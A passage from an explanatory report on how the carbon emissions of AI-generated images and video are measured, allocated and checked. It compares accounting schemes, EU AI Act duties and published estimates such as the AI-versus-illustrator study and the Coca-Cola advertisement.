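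Developers can cause similar confusion when they publish a total for a model beside a figure for one answer. In 2025, the French developer Mistral disclosed 20,400 tonnes of CO2e over 18 months for one of its text models, and 1.14 g for a 400-token answer. ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* describes the assessments of Mistral's models as covering both training and inference, but the 1.14 g includes only the marginal emissions of one answer and excludes training and the user's device.

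About 18 billion such answers would emit 20,400 tonnes. If the model gave only 5 billion, their marginal emissions would be 5,700 tonnes, leaving 14,700 tonnes, or 2.94 g per answer. An attributional figure would then be 4.08 g, more than three times the published 1.14 g. The disclosure is still more useful than the 1.14 g figure alone, because anyone who learns the number of answers can do this calculation.

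### The case for product category rules

Standards that cover every kind of AI system can't go into much detail about image generators. Product category rules could, since they specify which processes to count for one kind of product and how to count them. France has had such rules for digital services in general since 2021, and AFNOR's method builds on them. Carbon Trust, which prefers to divide a video model's training emissions by energy use, has called for product category rules for AI.

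In July 2026, Bashir, Grimaldi and colleagues, in *Amortizing AI Training Carbon Footprint*, wrote that nothing equivalent exists for training AI models. The group, all from Amazon, wants such rules but considers a full set premature, because there is too little agreement on scope and too little data. It proposes three tiers of reporting instead:

- Figures that companies can report now. These cover the final training run, including idle power and cooling, with public estimates for hardware and the grid's annual average carbon intensity.
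- Figures that need better records, such as the energy used in experiments and data processing, and hourly carbon intensity.
- Figures that need agreement on method, such as how to divide a base model among derived models, and whether to use location-based or market-based factors.

Counting emissions only from the final training run onward leaves out much of a project's emissions. The final run produced about half of the project's emissions for the text model OLMo, 37% for the text model BLOOM and only 4% for the speech model Moshi, which a new laboratory built from scratch. Bashir and colleagues estimate that a whole project emits two to three times as much as its final run for familiar designs, and up to 25 times as much for new ones.

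Comparing only final runs can therefore rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose model A's final run emits 100 tonnes and model B's emits 200, but A is a new design with a multiplier of 25 and B is a familiar design with a multiplier of two. Model A's whole project then emitted 2,500 tonnes and model B's emitted 400. Bashir and colleagues partly guard against this by requiring companies to estimate the size of whatever they leave out and report it.

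They are right that the third tier needs agreement, because L.1801 and AFNOR's method already have conflicting rules on grid factors. But they overlook two points that L.1801 had covered five months earlier. They write that no standard specifies whether updating a model starts a new life cycle, but L.1801 has a rule for this, at least for AI systems. They also write that no standard requires companies to report energy alongside carbon, but L.1801 makes climate change a mandatory category and lists energy use, with training and inference separate, among the items to report.

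For base models, they list three conventions. The original developer could report all the training emissions, each company that uses the model could declare a fraction, or the developer could publish a factor per download or per request. A factor per download is simple but would produce odd results for images. If training emits 100 tonnes and people download the model 82,000 times, each download is assigned about 1.2 kg. That is 120 g per image for someone who makes ten images and deletes the model, but 0.012 g per image for someone who makes 100,000.

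Rules for image generators alone may be less premature than rules for all AI training, because researchers have already measured how size, precision and the number of steps affect an image's energy use. A first version could set a few standard sizes and a quality test, and require developers to report total training emissions and the forecast number of images on separate lines. Developers could start using it before anyone settles how to divide a base model's emissions.

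### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which include large models that handle both text and images, to document each model's known or estimated energy consumption. According to the Green Software Foundation, the duty began on 2 August 2025, and models released before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

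The EU's AI Office can demand the documentation, but providers don't have to publish it. A code of practice details what providers should document, including the energy used in training and, where applicable, in inference. It also lets them claim an exemption if they lack critical information from the company that supplies their computing or hardware. The foundation calls this a loophole. It could help a developer that, like one organisation in the foundation's trial, has no power readings for hardware owned by someone else.

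Providers of open-source models have lighter duties unless their models count as posing systemic risk, which depends mainly on how much computation was used in training. Outside researchers can't measure the energy use of closed models, and the data on it stay with the regulator.

The Act doesn't require carbon figures, leaves out hardware manufacturing and prescribes no method of measurement. Emissions depend on the local grid, so the same 1,000 MWh training run would emit about 20 tonnes in Sweden and 700 tonnes in Poland. The foundation sees the lack of carbon figures as a weakness, though it concedes that energy figures are easier to verify and avoid disputes over grid factors.

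A reliable energy total would arguably be more useful than a finished carbon figure for dividing training emissions among images. Readers could apply their own carbon intensity and allocation rule, and would otherwise need only the number of images. The greater problem is that they don't have access to the energy total.

These duties may change, as the EU has continued to revise the Act. *SCI for AI*, a Green Software Foundation article on the Act's environmental provisions, mentions recent simplification measures and advises companies to check the current requirements. The European Commission must also request standards for reducing AI systems' energy use and report on progress by 2 August 2028, possibly with binding measures if the standards prove inadequate. It has shown interest in an energy and emissions label for AI.

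European standards bodies are drafting a standard, prEN 18287. According to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18287 AI Requirements and guidance for the environmental impact evaluation*, it will include a harmonised calculation method and reporting guidelines. If an EU label relied on such a method, the method's rule for dividing training emissions would matter far more than the rules in today's voluntary schemes.

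### One image model under three schemes

| Scheme | Who reports | Unit | Is training included? | How is training divided? | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCI for AI | Providers | One image; for training, one operation, token or parameter | Only in the provider score | Not among images | No |
| AFNOR Spec 2314 | Producers and providers | One year for x requests | Yes, with failed runs | All to the year assessed; shared component models by lifetime inferences | No |
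| L.1801 and ES 204 135 | Anyone assessing an AI system | Bytes, as an example | Yes, and also shown separately | By estimated inferences and number of derived models | No |
| AI Energy Score | The project, from its own tests | 1,000 requests | No | Not applicable | No |
| EcoLogits | Users of the tool | One request | No | Not applicable | No |
| Tiers of Bashir and colleagues | Developers | Depends on the type of model | Yes, starting with the final run | By lifetime use, with base models undecided | No, a proposal |
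| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models | The whole model | Yes, as energy | Not divided | Yes |

Suppose a developer uses 1,000 MWh to train an image model with 10 billion parameters. The model makes 500 million images a year for two years, one per request, at 1 Wh each. The local grid emits 410 g per kilowatt-hour, but the developer's electricity contracts give a market-based figure of 110 g. This example excludes hardware, networks and users' devices.

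Under SCI for AI, the developer reports 0.41 g per image. Training emissions appear only in the provider score, for example as 0.041 g per parameter.

With AFNOR's formula, the first year's images emit 205 tonnes and training adds 410 tonnes. That makes 615 tonnes, or 1.23 g per image.

L.1801 recommends the market-based factor, which gives 0.11 g for generating an image. Training comes to 110 tonnes, which the developer divides among the expected billion images, adding 0.11 g to each. The total is 0.22 g per image, about half the SCI for AI figure, even though the L.1801 total includes training.

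The L.1801 total would be 0.82 g if it used the local grid's carbon intensity. AFNOR's figure would still be 0.41 g higher because its formula assigns all the training to the first year. A developer that followed L.1801 could therefore advertise per-image emissions less than a fifth of those of a rival that followed AFNOR, even if both ran the same model in the same data centre on the same contracts.

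## Using and checking a published per-image figure

Per-image figures can be useful even when they depend heavily on the method, because some methodological choices don't affect a comparison. Which choices matter depends on what the reader wants to know.

### Choosing a model or a setting

Two settings of the same model are the easiest to compare, because equal shares of training emissions cancel out. With Qwen-Image, a 512×512 image uses 1.12 Wh and a 1024×1024 image uses 3.58 Wh, so choosing the smaller one saves 1.0 g of emissions if the grid emits 410 g per kilowatt-hour. The grid's carbon intensity changes how many grams are saved but not which setting emits less.

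Users should compare emissions in grams, because percentage savings depend on whether the figures include training. The smaller picture emits 1.0 g less in both cases, but that is a 69% saving if training is left out and a 41% saving if each image also has a 1 g training share.

A user choosing between two models should subtract the emissions from completed training from both figures. If the models come from different providers, the method of accounting for electricity still matters. Suppose provider A publishes a market-based figure of 0.2 g and provider B a location-based figure of 0.5 g. If A's electricity contracts lower its figure by the same proportion as Google's do, A's location-based figure is about 0.74 g, and the ranking reverses. Watt-hours per image at the same settings and the location of each data centre would be more useful than either published figure.

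### Filling in a company's inventory

An emissions inventory lists a company's emissions for a year. The GHG Protocol divides them into Scope 1 (the company's own fuel use and other direct emissions), Scope 2 (purchased electricity) and Scope 3 (all other emissions from its supply chain and the use of its products). Emissions from images that a company buys from an AI service usually belong in Scope 3, as purchased services.

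*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* offers three ways to estimate these emissions, depending on the data a company has. The crudest, the Spend Tier, multiplies the company's AI spending by 0.134 kg of CO2e per dollar, an average for data processing and hosting. The Activity Tier bases the estimate on how much the company uses AI, and the Provider Tier uses figures from the provider.

The difference can be large for images. If a company buys 200,000 images at an assumed 5 cents each, the Spend Tier gives 1,340 kg. At the worked example's 0.53 g per image, the same images emit 106 kg. Halving the price would halve the Spend Tier result, even if the images stayed the same. The white paper's other two tiers use a unit of a million tokens, which suits text, so a company that buys images would need to record how many it bought at each size.

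Companies that improve their method should restate their emissions for earlier years. In the white paper's example of a company spending $100,000, moving from the Spend Tier to the detailed Activity Tier lowers the calculated total by 60%, from 13.4 to 5.4 tonnes, although the company's use of AI has not changed.

#### Why inference data come first

The white paper ranks the data it wants from providers. It classes energy per token, operational emissions and the region of the data centre as essential, but puts training emissions in the second rank. It gives three reasons for this:

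- For widely used models, each token's share of training is small.
- Customers and providers can reduce inference emissions by choosing cleaner electricity, another region or a more efficient model, but can't undo training.
- Developers regard training data as more commercially sensitive.

The second reason is persuasive for a company that wants to cut its emissions. The first is harder to reconcile with the white paper's own example, in which training makes up about a third or more of the footprint. The white paper attributes this share to assuming a lifetime use at the lower end of its range, but elsewhere it calls the same number, 100 trillion tokens, its central estimate. Training makes up 83% of the total at a lifetime use of 10 trillion tokens and 5% at a quadrillion. Its share could easily be closer to 83% for an image model that its developer replaces within weeks.

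The white paper keeps training in the inventory as a separate line, which is easy to count twice. Its example describes training as adding 1.8 tonnes, but the 5.4 tonnes already include that amount. Electricity accounts for about 3.5 tonnes, and training for nearly all the rest. A company that added the 1.8 tonnes again would report 7.2 tonnes.

#### When two companies report the same training

For example, a developer might cause 1,000 tonnes of emissions by training a model in its own data centre and report them under Scope 2 for that year. Over the next two years, its customers might report shares of the same emissions under Scope 3 that also add up to 1,000 tonnes. The developer's and customers' inventories would then include 2,000 tonnes for this training, and the power company would report the emissions a third time under its own Scope 1.

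None of these companies has made a mistake, because an inventory shows which emissions a company's activities depend on and isn't meant to be added to other companies' inventories. The total for an economy is the sum of Scope 1 emissions alone. The test of no double counting still applies within each inventory and to the customers' shares, which together shouldn't exceed 1,000 tonnes.

The white paper advises customers to copy the developer's training figure rather than reconstruct it, and to use a default of 0.1 kg per million tokens for large cloud providers if the developer discloses nothing. A developer may disclose more than one figure. For training its text model Llama 3.3, Meta reports 11,390 tonnes by the location-based method and zero by the market-based method, and neither figure includes cooling. The white paper recommends that customers report emissions by both methods.

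A customer's inventory total is often the same whether the developer divides training emissions by image count or by energy use, because the two rules agree for any customer that buys small and large images in the same proportions as everyone else. The forecast of lifetime use, the amount of training included and the method of accounting for electricity affect the total much more.

### Comparing an AI image with an illustrator's

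Tomlinson, Black and colleagues (2024), in *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI*, found that AI systems emit 310 to 2,900 times less CO2e per image than human illustrators. These are the estimates behind that range:

| | CO2e per image | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 | 2.2 g | The study's figure for a ChatGPT query, including 1.84 g for training |
| Midjourney | 1.9 g | 40 seconds on one A100 processor, without training |
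| Illustrator in the United States | 5,500 g | 3.2 hours' share of 15 tonnes a year |
| Illustrator in India | 690 g | 3.2 hours' share of 1.9 tonnes a year |
| Laptop used for 3.2 hours | 100 g | Electricity only |

The training share assumes that OpenAI retrained GPT-3 from scratch every month, emitting 552 tonnes each time, and that users sent 10 million queries a day. Tomlinson and colleagues applied the result to DALL·E 2 because they took it to be based on GPT-3. DALL·E 2 is a diffusion model with its own training, so the GPT-3 figure is a poor basis for its training share. The error hardly affects the conclusion, because even with ten times the training share, DALL·E 2 would still emit nearly 300 times less than the American illustrator.

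How the study treats the illustrator matters far more. It calculates the 3.2 hours by dividing an average project price of $200 by an hourly rate of $62.50. It then assigns the picture the average person's emissions for that time, which include heating, travel and food. But an illustrator who loses the commission to an AI tool still eats and heats a home. The client therefore avoids at most the laptop's 100 g, and less if the illustrator uses the laptop for something else.

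Stefan Pauliuk made a similar objection in the International Society for Industrial Ecology's *Flawed 'LCA' study on AI gives false impression*, and called the problem the study's largest flaw. Pauliuk would count food and the office space used, but not holidays or home heating. Pauliuk also objected that people generate many AI images to get one they can use, and that the study leaves out or poorly documents memory, network equipment, cooling and buildings. Pauliuk still expected AI to perform much better per unit of output, and criticised the method more than the result.

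The objection about missing equipment is correct but makes little difference to the comparison. At Google, a full count of operational energy was 2.4 times a narrow one, and a correction of that size would still leave the American illustrator's emissions more than 1,000 times Midjourney's. The number of attempts matters more, especially when the user's own time is also counted. For writing, Tomlinson and colleagues themselves note that, by their method, an American who spends about a minute on a query is responsible for 30 g of emissions, about 15 times the AI's.

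The next table applies this to Midjourney. Its last two rows use the estimate that the architecture students generated 52 pictures for each one they kept, and the roughly 27 minutes they spent on each view.

| What the comparison counts | AI | Illustrator | Illustrator ÷ AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI image; living emissions for the illustrator only | 1.9 g | 5,500 g | 2,900 |
| One AI image; living emissions for both people | 32 g | 5,500 g | 170 |
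| 52 AI images; living emissions for both people | 860 g | 5,500 g | 6 |
| 52 AI images; laptops but no living emissions | 113 g | 100 g | 0.9 |

The students' task wasn't a typical commission, so the last two rows are no better as general estimates than the first. With the worked example's 0.53 g per image, the AI figure in the last row would be 42 g, less than half the illustrator's. An AI image can plausibly cause lower emissions than a drawn one, but the factor of 2,900 comes mostly from including the emissions of the illustrator's daily life and leaving out those of the AI user's.

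Before the study appeared in a journal, Sasha Luccioni, whose measurements it used, told VentureBeat that its approach was flawed and that the data needed for accurate estimates remained secret. Tomlinson replied that the version under peer review engaged more with life cycle assessment, and co-author Donald Patterson conceded that total energy is hard to analyse because everything is connected. In October, UC Irvine (2023) quoted Tomlinson as saying that none of the discussion had made the core analysis seem incorrect. These replies came before Pauliuk's criticism and don't address it.

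### A film scene made with and without AI

A fairer comparison is with what people would have done without the AI tool, but the result depends heavily on the method. In *Beyond Counting Carbon* (2025), Cook, Jacob and colleagues, including Berthelot, reviewed ways of assessing AI's net effect on emissions. When they recalculated a published case study using principles common to most frameworks, the result changed greatly. They concluded that current frameworks aren't accurate enough to inform decisions about AI's environmental impact, partly because the frameworks handle AI's indirect effects poorly.

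Carbon Trust had a better basis for comparison than most, because the visual-effects studio in its case study had considered a real alternative. The studio used AI to replace the plain background in footage of a fast-moving scene with a more complex one. Its backup plan was to build the background as a 3D model and render it in the usual way. The comparison covers only the effects work on the 53-second scene, since the filming was the same either way.

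| On the American grid | Work required | CO2e |
|---|---|---|
| AI, as the studio did it | 2,137 clips | 900 to 2,100 kg |
| AI, with three times as many clips | About 6,400 clips | 2,000 to 5,500 kg |
| Conventional rendering | 66,000 to 201,000 computer hours | 8,500 to 25,000 kg |

The upper figure for rendering assumes about three times as many computer hours as the lower one, so it is best to compare it with the second row. On that basis, rendering emits at least four times as much as AI for both the smaller and the larger amount of work.

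Even with training included, the AI scene's estimated emissions are lower than those of rendering. At the high end, training accounts for about 1,200 kg of the AI scene's 2,100 kg, or 57%. Training emissions would have to be more than six times as large for the AI version to match the lowest estimate for rendering.

The estimate for rendering is less certain than it looks. Carbon Trust measured electricity use for the clips that the studio made on its own computers, but it had to estimate the rendering hours from the studio's earlier projects. The AI version used 720p clips, and Carbon Trust estimated the emissions from enlarging the best ones partly from the price of the service, which is a weak guide to energy use.

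Location can remove the advantage. Carbon Trust found no significant difference between rendering on a studio's computers in Britain and generating 1080p clips in American data centres. If a documentary maker uses AI for a historical scene they could not otherwise have afforded, all the emissions are additional. Carbon Trust, whose report was funded in part by the BBC, Netflix, Sky and Spotify, warns against applying its result to other productions.

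### Six checks

*Misinformation by Omission* (2025) argues that missing data lead to misconceptions about AI's environmental effects, and that overestimates then make developers even less willing to disclose. Readers can catch many of the worst errors themselves:

| Check | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Unit | Whether the figure is for a generated picture, a request, a published picture or one that somebody kept |
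| Settings | The model, size, steps, precision and hardware, and whether they match the service in question |
| Boundary | Whether the figure includes the whole server, idle machines, cooling, hardware manufacture and users' devices |
| Training rule | Which runs count, and what number of images or amount of energy divides them |
| Grid | The carbon intensity, its location, and whether it is market-based |
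| Arithmetic | Whether the inputs multiply out to the result and the parts add up to the total |

The settings check should also cover the difference between a laboratory and a commercial service. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* cites a finding that laboratory benchmarks overstate the inference energy of text models by 4 to 20 times, mainly because commercial services process many requests together. The error is probably smaller for image generators, which save less energy by processing requests together.

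A figure's arithmetic is worth checking early because the check needs no outside data. Dividing a published total by the number of images often shows at once whether something is wrong.

### The estimate of 139 Wh per image

In *Quantifying the Climate Risk of Generative AI* (2025), Kausar, Latif and colleagues introduced a method called G-TRACE and applied it to the trend for AI images in the style of Studio Ghibli. They estimated that 25.8 million images accounted for 4,309 MWh of energy and 2,068 tonnes of CO2. The calculation starts from 139 Wh per image, about 48 times the 2.9 Wh average that Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell published in 2024.

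Kausar and colleagues estimated how many images people generated by counting social media posts with Ghibli hashtags from May 2024 to May 2025, which is a doubtful measure. Fans also use these hashtags for the films, and the OpenAI tool that started the trend only came out in March 2025. On the other hand, the count excludes images that people generated but never posted. The paper describes corrections for irrelevant and duplicate posts, yet its TikTok count of 11.3 million is slightly higher than the combined total for its hashtags, 11.1 million.

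The experiment's settings explain most of the 139 Wh. It used laptops and phones to run neural style transfer, a 2016 technique that repaints a single picture through many rounds of optimisation. At 1024×1024 pixels, this took 48 minutes on a laptop with a graphics processor and about three hours on a mid-range phone. A laptop drawing 173 watts for 48 minutes would use about 139 Wh, so the figure is believable for that task. But it is a poor guide to the energy use of an image service that runs a different kind of model in a data centre. Even on the same laptop, a 512×512 picture took less than two minutes, or about 5.5 Wh at the same power.

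Kausar and colleagues also list estimates from other research, including 15 Wh per image for Stable Diffusion and 10 Wh for DALL·E 2. (The 2.9 Wh in that list is for a GPT-4 text query and has nothing to do with the image measurement.)

The calculation covers inference but excludes hardware manufacture and training, so the training rule can't explain the high result. It multiplies 139 Wh by a PUE of 1.2 to get 167 Wh, which adds a data centre's cooling to a figure from laptops and phones.

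The grid and arithmetic checks are easiest to do together. The last two columns divide the published numbers:

| | Images | Electricity | Emissions | Per image | Per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 11.3 million | 1,875 MWh | 900 t | 166 Wh | 480 g |
| Instagram | 4.9 million | 779 MWh | 375 t | 159 Wh | 481 g |
| Pinterest and Facebook | 7.6 million | 1,655 MWh | 616 t | 218 Wh | 372 g |
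| Sum of the platforms | 23.8 million | 4,309 MWh | 1,891 t | 181 Wh | 439 g |
| Published total | 25.8 million | 4,309 MWh | 2,068 t | 167 Wh | 480 g |

The published electricity total equals 25.8 million images multiplied by 167 Wh per image. The platform figures don't match this total, and they leave 2 million images and 177 tonnes of emissions unexplained. The electricity per image for Pinterest and Facebook is also higher than the inputs allow, and their carbon intensity is lower than that of the other two platforms.

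Another table in the paper gives different results again. It lists 24.3 million posts on six platforms, which used 1,519 MWh, or 62.5 Wh per post, and emitted 575 tonnes, little more than a quarter of the headline emissions. Elsewhere, the paper gives 62.5 grams of CO2 per image for the American grid, so somebody may have entered grams as watt-hours and then multiplied by the grid's carbon intensity a second time.

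At 2.9 Wh per image and 480 g per kilowatt-hour, 25.8 million images would use 75 MWh and emit 36 tonnes. This estimate is rough because OpenAI doesn't publish the energy use of its image tools, but tens of tonnes is much more plausible than two thousand.

### The Coca-Cola advertisement

The two estimates for Coca-Cola's one-minute 2025 holiday advertisement pass the arithmetic check. Both start from the 70,000 clips the advertisement's creators reported. The writer Ketan Joshi estimated 70 MWh of electricity and 27 tonnes of emissions, which implies 1,000 Wh per clip and 386 g per kilowatt-hour. Carbon Trust showed that 90 Wh per clip and 410 g per kilowatt-hour would give 2.6 tonnes. The carbon intensities are nearly the same, so the tenfold gap comes from the energy per clip.

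The settings could account for all of it. Carbon Trust's 90 Wh is for a 5.4-second clip at 15 frames per second. Its estimates for longer and sharper clips, mentioned earlier, give very different totals at 410 g per kilowatt-hour:

| Each clip | Energy per clip | 70,000 clips |
|---|---|---|
| 5.4 seconds, 720p, 15 frames per second | 90 Wh | 2.6 tonnes |
| 8 seconds, 720p, 24 frames per second | 381 Wh | 10.9 tonnes |
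| 8 seconds, 1080p, 24 frames per second | 1,847 Wh | 53 tonnes |

Joshi's 1,000 Wh falls between the values in the last two rows, so it isn't obviously too high. All three values come from measurements of one small open model, but the advertisement's creators may have used models that need more or less energy.

Carbon Trust's 2.6 tonnes cover only electricity, at 37 g per clip. Its main result for the same kind of clip is a life cycle estimate of 50 to 100 g, which includes training and hardware and raises the total to between 3.5 and 7 tonnes. The choice of training rule therefore matters here, but less than the length and resolution of the clips, which the creators could look up in their own files.
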